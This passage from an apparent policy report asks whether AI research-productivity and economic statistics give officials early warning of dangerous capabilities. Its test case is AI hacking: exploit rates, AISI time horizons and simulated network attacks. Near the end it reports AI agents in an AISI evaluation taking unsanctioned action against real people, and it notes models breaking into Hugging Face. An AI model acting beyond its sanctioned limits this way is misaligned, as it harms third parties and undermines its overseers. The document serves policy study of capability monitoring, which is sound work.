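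METR found no evidence of bottlenecks at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. This favours a higher value of $m$, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers can't judge how thoroughly METR could look for them.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. That is consistent with METR's finding that progress has accelerated, because AI laboratories also keep adding people and chips. If $d$ is 1.5, $m$ is 1.2, and outside resources multiply research effort by a further 1.4 before the next doubling begins, total effort rises by a factor of 1.68 and the next doubling takes about 10.7 months instead of 12. In this case, progress would slow down if investors stopped paying for more resources.

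The strength of the loop also determines how useful a warning is. Suppose again that one doubling took 12 months, that the official can recognise a surge only after the next doubling finishes in less time than that, and that reporting takes another 3 months. Suppose also that a dangerous capability arrives after two further doublings, which would take 24 months without acceleration.

| Each doubling's length relative to the last ($d/m$) | Length of the next doubling (months) | Speed-up the official observes | Warning after she reads the report (months) |
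|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 1.1× | 15.5 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 1.3× | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2× | 1.5 |

If the loop is weak, the official has plenty of time to respond, but a speed-up of 1.1 is at the bottom of METR's range and could easily be an artefact of the analysis. The dangerous capability would also arrive less than six months sooner. If the loop is strong, the speed-up is a doubling, which is much harder to dismiss, but the capability arrives more than nineteen months sooner and the official has six weeks to respond.

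She can't tell from one doubling of the pace which situation she is in. If the laboratory got a one-time gain from a better coding tool and the pace then stayed constant, the remaining two doublings would take 6 months each, and she would have 9 months of warning. In a strong loop, they would take 3 months and then 1.5. She could distinguish the two cases by how long the first of these doublings took, but with a three-month reporting delay, she would learn that she was in a strong loop six weeks after the dangerous capability had arrived.

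## Manufacturing and economy-wide statistics as signals

Outsiders can check little of what AI laboratories report about their own speed. But government agencies publish figures every month or quarter on the growth of American chip output, data-centre construction and productivity, and no AI company can redact them. These figures would give the official an independent way to confirm a surge, if the figures change early enough.

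### Why factories respond later than laboratories

A chip plant takes much longer than a laboratory to benefit from better AI. Suppose an AI system designs a better way to etch circuits. The plant has to modify its machines or order new ones, which can take suppliers months to build. It then has to run test batches until it can show customers that the new chips are as reliable as the old ones, a step called qualification. If the plant has no room for the new machines, it first has to expand the building, which usually takes years.

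Shortages of memory or electricity can cancel the gain from making more processors. A given design of AI server needs processors and memory in fixed proportions, so 20% more processors add nothing to the supply of servers if the memory makers are at full capacity. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, report that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI processors use, is becoming a binding constraint as models grow. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Servers also need electricity, and a new power station or transmission line can take longer to build than the data centre it serves.

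Each month of these delays shortens the official's lead time by a month. In the earlier example with a four-month doubling time, a 12-month adoption lag left her 2.3 months of warning. If a factory needs three years to turn a useful model into higher output, she reads about the surge almost 22 months after the dangerous capability first exists.

Spending on data-centre construction moves much earlier, because companies put up the buildings before they install the computers. Soto and colleagues call it a leading indicator of the computing power that companies expect to need. But this spending measures investment in AI, and it would rise just as fast if AI were no help in construction work.

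### Measured and claimed gains in chips and robots

Claims about AI in chip design often concern one step of a long process. Suppose a seller of design software reports that its AI lays out a circuit in half the usual time. If layout usually takes 4 of the 30 months between the first sketch of a chip and its mass production, the AI shortens the process by 2 months, or about 7%. Even if the seller's claim is accurate, the plant would still produce the same number of chips each month.

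Public statistics have the opposite weakness, since they cover whole industries but can't isolate AI's contribution. The US Federal Reserve's index of semiconductor production rises whether AI has made a plant more efficient or a company has opened another plant. The index also covers only the United States, while factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A surge in Taiwanese production could appear in American statistics mainly as a rise in imports.

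The national accounts don't help either, because they have no line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) therefore estimates its effects indirectly from industry data. The paper's main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

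The evidence on robotics is mostly about expectations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which expect to use more robots and autonomous vehicles within three years. The gap between current and expected use is relatively large for these technologies. Such forecasts deserve some scepticism. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that measured gains from AI were smaller than the executives perceived. Forecasts from companies that sell robots deserve more scepticism, because those companies have even more reason to be optimistic.

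None of these sources records an AI-driven surge in the production of chips or robots in 2025 or 2026. The official can't conclude much from this, because a surge that began in a few plants would hardly affect the figures for a whole industry.

### The productivity J-curve

Adopting AI can lower a factory's productivity before raising it. Managers have to rearrange production lines and retrain staff, and they may run the old process alongside the new one in case the AI fails. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a graph, output per unit of input dips and then rises past its old level.

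The best evidence for it in factories comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper that uses two large US Census Bureau datasets. One is a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants in 2021, to which 68% responded. It asked whether plants used AI for tasks such as quality control and maintenance, and whether they had specific technologies such as machine vision. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, so the researchers could compare each firm with its own past.

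Only about 23% of plants used any AI in 2021. The researchers combined the survey answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. After controlling for many other plant features, they found that a plant one standard deviation higher on this index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined).

That comparison could mislead if the plants that chose AI differed from the rest in ways the survey missed. McElheran and colleagues therefore used differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back as a kind of natural experiment. They estimated that adopting AI lowered productivity by about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt depended on having those skills. They warn that the figure does not represent digitally advanced factories, which were ready for AI and would have adopted it anyway.

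Other changes suggest the losses were real, not just an accounting problem. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants lost the most, and roughly half of their loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production problems.

Early adopters that survived grew faster later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. McElheran and colleagues can't determine when the average plant breaks even, because they don't know what year each one adopted AI. The study also predates large language models. Newer AI may need less reorganisation when it comes as ordinary office software, but a production-line robot still has to work with everything around it.

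The J-curve complicates the proposal because an industry's productivity can fall while its use of AI is growing fastest. In the invented example below, all plants are the same size. Each is 10% less productive than before adoption for the first two years after adopting AI, and 15% more productive than before adoption from the third year on.

| Year | Plants using AI | Industry's productivity compared with the start |
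|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.5% |
| 2 | 15% | −1.5% |
| 3 | 35% | −2.3% |
| 4 | 75% | −3.8% |
| 5 | 100% | −1.3% |
| 6 | 100% | +8.8% |
| 7 | 100% | +15.0% |

Productivity is lowest in year 4, when 40% of the plants adopt AI at once, and surges in year 6, after every plant has adopted it. An official who watched only productivity would believe for five years that AI was useless in factories. Robot purchases could give her earlier notice because they rise while plants are still reorganising, but they would also rise if the robots turned out to be a waste of money.

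### Stanford's tracker of economic transformation

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, formerly the Takeoff Tracker, is the most systematic attempt to find AI's effects in national statistics. It looks for signs that the United States is approaching explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains how AI could cause such growth. Labour is probably the only major input that can't readily expand along with the economy. If AI could replace workers in nearly all tasks, an economy could spend its output on more machines and AI systems, which would produce more output. Epoch thinks growth is about as likely as not to reach at least 30% a year by the end of the century.

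Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether such a change is coming, and the tracker uses three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Stanford omits two others because timely estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are hard to maintain, and no regular data exist on productivity gains missing from the official accounts. It also omits the sixth, a rising ratio of capital to output. Stanford's researchers think this ratio could rise at first and later fall as each machine produced more, so they can't tell which direction would be a warning.

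They add other measures, such as interest rates and energy use, to make 12 indicators. For each one, they fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019 and take the trend's value in 2010. They then simulate where the indicator might be now if its underlying level had stayed at that value. If the indicator's average over the past year is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, they count it as mild evidence of transformation, and at or above the 95th, as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

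In June 2026 the tracker showed seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong. The update of 1 July moved real interest rates from neutral to mild:

| Rating, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy consumption; capital share in electronics; highest capital share in any industry |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
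| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The Stanford researchers still see no decisive evidence of transformation, and their method supports that caution. Both of the strong indicators were already rising before 2019 and have simply kept rising. A share that grew by half a percentage point a year would now be eight points above its 2010 level without any acceleration. The researchers deliberately chose a rule that counts such steady growth because they regard a persistent trend as evidence, but a productivity surge requires a departure from trend.

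By chance alone, about two of the other ten indicators would fall in the mild or strong categories, and four did. If the ten moved independently, four or more would fall in those categories about 12% of the time. But they share many causes, which makes such clusters more common. Interest rates, for example, can rise because investors expect AI to make everyone richer, but also because governments borrow more.

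The capital share in electronics is the indicator closest to the making of AI hardware. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up with owners of capital, counting every supplier along the way. Let $\kappa$ be the part of each dollar that a plant pays to owners of capital, $m$ the part it pays to suppliers, and $k_s$ the capital share of those suppliers, calculated in the same way. The plant's network-adjusted capital share is then

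$$k = \kappa + m\,k_s$$

Suppose a plant pays 30 cents of each dollar to capital, 20 cents to workers and 50 cents to suppliers whose own capital share is 60%. Including the capital share of its suppliers, the plant's capital share is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60%. If the plant replaces all its workers with machines and the 20 cents goes to capital, the share rises to 80%. It reaches 100% only when the suppliers, and their suppliers down to the mines, need no workers either. Production would then be fully self-replicating, because machines could make more machines without human labour.

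This measure is well designed for the purpose, and it shows no movement toward automation, since capital's share of income in electronics is flat or falling slightly. A future rise would not necessarily mean automation. Profits normally count as income from capital, so a memory shortage that let chip makers charge more could also raise the share.

Economists also disagree about productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab and co-wrote the factory study, estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the country was leaving the low part of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

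His own lab's tracker rates labour productivity growth as neutral. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI and found that productivity trends in the most and least exposed groups stayed fairly consistent over time. If AI were behind the national improvement, productivity should have started to grow faster in the most exposed industries than in the others.

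### Why a research surge could be invisible

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to expect little change in national statistics even if AI research accelerates sharply. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private companies, and Epoch doubles the figure to allow for public research. Research therefore explains about a fifth of the growth. Much of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment and from other sources such as better management and learning on the job.

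Epoch concludes that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work, because American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Spending could understate the value of research, which brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it. But Epoch argues that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, published estimates imply that a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour.

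As a rough calculation, suppose AI research makes up 5% of private research and contributes in proportion, adding 0.01 percentage points to annual growth. If AI doubled the productivity of AI research, national growth would rise by another 0.01 points. Economists can't agree on what caused the 1.3-point improvement that Brynjolfsson estimated for 2025, which is more than 100 times as large. Better AI could eventually raise growth much more, but only after other industries had put it to use.

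The spending behind the research is easier to find. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centres and computing equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although equipment imports offset much of that contribution. An official could therefore see an investment boom in the national accounts without knowing whether research had become more productive.

Epoch also expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. If it is right, the public would see great disruption first, which would help her. Its main example is medical scientists. It judged that only 6 of their 14 typical tasks needed nothing more than abstract reasoning, and many of the others involved handling samples, operating equipment or directing studies. This is persuasive for medicine and probably for chip manufacture, where researchers also need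 laboratories, but much less so for AI software, where most of the work happens on computers. By August 2026 AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while Stanford's tracker had found no decisive sign of change in the wider economy. Full automation could still follow the order Epoch expects, but partial automation of AI research has already gone a long way without that disruption.

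National economic growth would be a clear signal of AI progress only after AI had already changed the economy a great deal. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models several paths to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, but by then AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work.

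### Dangers that depend on factories

Manufacturing data are more useful for predicting dangers that require manufacturing. A government that wanted a million autonomous drones would need motors, chips and assembly lines, and would face many of the same delays as a company making delivery robots. In Kokotajlo's terms, the dangerous use would be delayed about as long as the useful one, so slow factories would no longer cause the signal to appear after the danger.

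A large robot workforce is another example, because it could let whoever controlled it, including an AI system, run an economy without the cooperation of human workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a hypothetical calculation of how fast such a workforce might grow. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and earns its owner 200% a year after running costs would pay for itself in about six months. If owners spent all the earnings on more robots, and factories could keep up, the number of robots would double every six months. Outside investment could speed up this growth.

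Even at that speed, going from 10,000 robots to 10 million would take ten doublings, or five years. An official who recognised the trend after a year, using figures three months old, would have almost four years left. She would be counting the dangerous robots directly, so she would not have to infer one skill from another. She would need figures on robots specifically, though, because 10,000 machines would make no visible difference to national output. National statistics cannot warn of biological weapons either, because although these also require physical production, a small laboratory might make dangerous quantities of them.

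AI models used for cyberattacks and persuasion can run on chips that companies have already installed. More chips would let an attacker run more copies of a hacking model, and might help a laboratory train a better one. But if chip output doubled next year, an official could not tell from the production figures whether any of those copies could break into a bank. The figures would be even less informative about persuasion, which depends far more on reaching an audience than on building more factories.

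## Cyberattack capability as a test of the idea

Hacking is the most favorable test case for the proposal. It shares more skills with AI research than persuasion does, and from late 2025 governments and companies tested AI systems' hacking ability often enough for the official to compare the results with the productivity signals.

An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might go wrong, run it to check the guess, and repair their own tools when they fail. Software engineers do much the same when they debug a program. Both kinds of work can involve long chains of steps in which one early mistake spoils the rest. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, notes that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that could carry out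 a whole attack alone would remove that limit. In September 2025, Withers saw only early signs of this ability and judged that models did better in controlled tests than in real operations.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that could let an outsider make the software misbehave. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake. An attacker needs both, but a defender can often fix a vulnerability without building an exploit. An AI model that is good only at finding vulnerabilities is therefore very useful to a software company but much less useful to a criminal.

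Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly such a model. In March 2026 the company described it as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's next model was much better at exploitation. Using vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

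According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, almost all of those 181 successes relied on the same two vulnerabilities, and the test left out several of the browser's usual protections. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two. It could exploit four different vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

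The useful skill did come before the dangerous one here, as the proposal assumes. But the public had only about a month between Anthropic's statement that its best released model was poor at exploiting vulnerabilities and its announcement that a new model was very good at exploiting them.

### How long a hacking task AI can finish

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, tracks their hacking skill with time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method. Models attempt self-contained tasks that each involve finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

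Each model may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This cap makes old and new models comparable, but it understates the newest models' abilities because they gain the most from extra tokens. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The yearly growth factors at these two rates are

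$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

so the revision roughly doubled the progress that an official should expect within a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then came out well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Its tasks were too easy to settle the question. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap and all six without it.

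The 4.7-month figure, which excludes those two models, depends less on any one result. Leaving out any single model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the doubling time for ordinary software work, which AISI calculates from METR's data as 4.2 months since late 2024. Similar doubling times are what one would expect if a common cause drove both skills, but they don't show which skill came first, because one could stay two doublings ahead of the other throughout.

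### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

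The other early range, Cooling Tower, involves technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
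| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and succeeded nine times between them, the newer one would still do at least this well about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the first version never finished, is better evidence that it had improved.

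These early ranges are also easier than real networks. The model starts with access, no one defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems. It also expected models to do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed.

Zero Energy answers part of the objection about weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the models found ways in that the designers had not intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, about 60% less on both counts. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours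 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.)

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so customers using the public versions could not expect the same help. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to alarms, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Even so, the NCSC titled its response to the jump since the spring *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

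OpenAI's own ratings rose over the same period. Its safety framework has two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and gave the model that rating on 1 September, about seven months after the High rating.

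### The cyber index and the surge in reported vulnerabilities

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared new models with a straight-line trend starting in early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), with a score in April that the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

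Some observers had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributes this partly to some early comparisons that used a previous, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored too close to the maximum to show any difference between them.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well models build exploits. To judge how well they find vulnerabilities, Epoch AI used public records from 21 organisations that had run Mythos Preview on their own software. The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is consistent with a model that is much better at finding vulnerabilities, but also with more searching. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. If discoveries rose in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on earlier models would have produced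 May's figure.

Other evidence also supports the spending explanation. The security company AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is suggestive at best, because recognising a known vulnerability may be much easier than finding an unknown one in a large program.

The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more telling. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl is a hard test, because even a much better tool will find few problems in code that others have already searched and fixed.

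Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding them may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities matter. Anthropic was also mostly concerned about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

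The surge in reported vulnerabilities could therefore mislead in both directions as an indicator. It was one of the few signs in spring 2026 that AI was raising output in real software work, and it coincided with the jump in hacking skill. But it measured the skill that had changed less, and a larger budget alone could have caused it.

### Whether general training was enough

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the same improvements produce skill in both hacking and software work, and any laboratory that greatly improves its coding models should expect them to get better at hacking too.

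GPT-5.5, which came from another company, was also ahead of trend in the same month, and the time horizons for hacking and software had been growing at similar rates. Both facts support this account. But it also has to explain why successful exploits rose from two to 181 while Anthropic's other tests showed much smaller gains. Anthropic reports, for instance, that the pass rate on a test of building a compiler rose from 66% for Opus 4.6 to 77% for Mythos Preview.

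The reason may be that attacks require long chains of steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the model has a probability $p$ of getting each one right, and any mistake ends the attack. The chance of success is then $p^{20}$, so raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it from about 1% to 36%. For a programmer who checks and corrects each step, the same improvement means 19 correct steps out of 20 instead of 16. Real models can often recover from mistakes, which makes the jump less abrupt, but a moderate gain in supervised work can still accompany a much larger gain in unsupervised attacks. A productivity measure based mostly on supervised work would capture only the moderate gain.

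Epoch's general index is harder to reconcile with the claim that hacking depends only on general ability. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14. If the claim were true, the best hacking scores should have stayed close to trend as well.

The earlier model of general ability $g$ and extra skill $k$ at computer tasks could explain this. If much of the gain was in $k$, hacking ability could have risen above trend while the average across all kinds of test stayed close to it. This fits the statement by Carlini and colleagues, which lists coding and autonomy alongside reasoning. If so, an official who watched only the general index would have missed the most important change.

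Outsiders can't check the statement directly because Anthropic doesn't publish its training tasks. The word "explicitly" also means the statement could be true even if training taught these skills indirectly. A model that practises finding and fixing bugs learns much of what an attacker needs, whether or not anyone labels the exercise as security. The public evidence makes it plausible that hacking skill followed from better coding, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from security-related training.

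### Which signals came first

The table lists each step in hacking capability beside the signals available to outsiders at the time. "Direct tests" include developers' ratings of their own models.

| Date | Step in hacking capability | Research signals | Economic signals | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | UK estimate: time horizon doubles every 8 months | METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down | No AI-driven surge in chips or robots | Fast progress in controlled tests, less in real operations |
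| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | METR's January update on software time horizons | No surge | OpenAI's rating, published with the model |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | Nothing about this model | No surge | Nothing about this model; in March, Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 weak at exploiting |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; first complete simulated attack | Same day: staff report about four times the output; Anthropic's capability trend steepens | No surge | Same day, from Anthropic; UK results soon after |
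| Late April to May 2026 | GPT-5.5 completes one range; newer Mythos Preview completes both | The April figures | No surge; reported vulnerabilities jump | UK results, including the 4.7-month doubling time |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Anthropic's June figures on code | Stanford's tracker: nothing decisive | Completed ranges; Epoch's cyber index |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | The June figures; new claims from OpenAI on 6 September and Anthropic on 17 September | Nothing decisive in July's tracker | OpenAI's August warning |
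| 1 December 2026 | UK reports that two models solved Zero Energy | Anthropic's 26% for AI-led work; METR's November finding of roughly doubled progress | Nothing decisive in July's tracker | Astra's Critical rating; UK tests of Astra in September |

The April step was the biggest surprise, and no research signal gave outsiders clear warning of it. Anthropic published its staff's productivity estimate on the day it announced Mythos Preview, but staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. If that version already had most of the final model's hacking skill, the estimate came six weeks after the capability.

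Direct tests did no better. In March, outsiders could read that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting vulnerabilities, but people inside the company were already using its successor.

Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads could not have helped anyone outside the company in April, because Anthropic published it only in September. The February figure, under 1%, would have falsely reassured even an official with access to it, shortly before a model much better at hacking appeared. In the four-cell table for warning systems, this is a missed event. The index reached 26% in August, months after the new models arrived. An adoption lag produces this pattern because a capable model can attack a network on its first day, but researchers need time to hand their work over to it.

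Code per engineer, which began to climb at Anthropic in 2025, supports the proposal better. Had the company published the figure every month, outsiders could have seen the rise perhaps a year before Mythos Preview. They saw it only in June 2026 because the company reported it late. Even with monthly figures, they might not have acted. The official could not have told from a steady rise through 2025 whether to expect an autonomous attacker in 2026 or 2028.

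#### Whether faster research caused the April jump

The productivity signal could also matter if AI-assisted research made the dangerous model arrive sooner. Anthropic looked for such a speedup using its own version of the general index. It fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen date and another to the later scores, then divided the second slope by the first. Depending on the date chosen, progress in the period leading to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as in the earlier period. Mythos Preview's score was quite uncertain, mainly because few benchmarks are hard enough for it.

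Anthropic nevertheless denied that AI had caused the acceleration. The people who made the advances said in interviews the AI models available to them had not helped much. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major independent research contributions, but when the company followed up, these turned out to be smaller than reported or different in kind. Anthropic concedes that the interviews are the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive.

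Anthropic also estimated that a fourfold gain in researchers' output was roughly ten times too small to double the pace of progress, which would take about a fortyfold gain. In the earlier formula, $40^a = 2$ gives an $a$ of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%.

If this account is right, the April jump did not depend on a surge in AI-assisted research, and an official waiting for such a surge would have waited too long. Later advances may have depended on one. In November, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic at the time, but that was after months of work with Mythos Preview and its successors. METR did not assess OpenAI, whose models produced the later results.

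#### Signals before the attack and the later tests

The research signals did better when measured against real damage. Anthropic's staff estimates were public three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and its figures on code were public about a month before. The first completed cyber range, in which an AI model took over a simulated company network, was also public in April and was a far more specific warning. It gave people good reason to worry about real networks, while knowing only that researchers felt four times as productive would still have left them guessing.

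Signs of AI capability in hacking and research appeared five days apart in September. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating on the 1st and announced its automated research intern on the 6th.

A research signal can predict the publication of a test result and still lag the capability that the test detects. Anthropic's index was public about eleven weeks before the Zero Energy result in December, and METR's assessment about four weeks before. But GPT-6 Astra had existed since 1 September at the latest. Unless it gained its hacking skill after that date, the index came at least two weeks after the capability and METR's assessment about two months after.

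The broad economic signals never moved clearly, so they neither led advances in cyberattack capability nor coincided with them. An official who relied on chip output or national productivity would have had no warning at any step.

### Using direct tests to look ahead

Direct tests can also serve as leading indicators if the official extrapolates from them, but the first trends were far too slow. Going from Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings. That would take more than three years if the time horizon doubled every 8 months, and nearly two years if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was solving every task of at least that length by spring 2026, only months after Sonnet 4.5 appeared. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, which would make the forecast look worse than it was, but the error is still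 large.

The gap between closed and open models gives a more useful lead time. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI explains that defenders with access to the best closed models can use the gap to prepare.

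If the newer gap held, an open model with Mythos Preview's April abilities would appear between August and November 2026. A national cybersecurity agency that learned of those abilities on 7 April would have had four to seven months to prepare, much more than any research signal offered. The forecast also doesn't require inferring one skill from another. Its weakness is that an open model could match an older closed one on most tests and still fall short at the long attacks that matter most.

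However, tests are becoming harder to maintain. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and The Jakarta Post reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had hoped to use it for several months, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the time such a range is ready, so its designers have to make it much harder than the models they can test could solve.

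Testing can also stop altogether. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could not resume most evaluations until around the start of October. OpenAI rated Astra Critical during that pause, so for several weeks the official relied more than usual on the developer's own claims.

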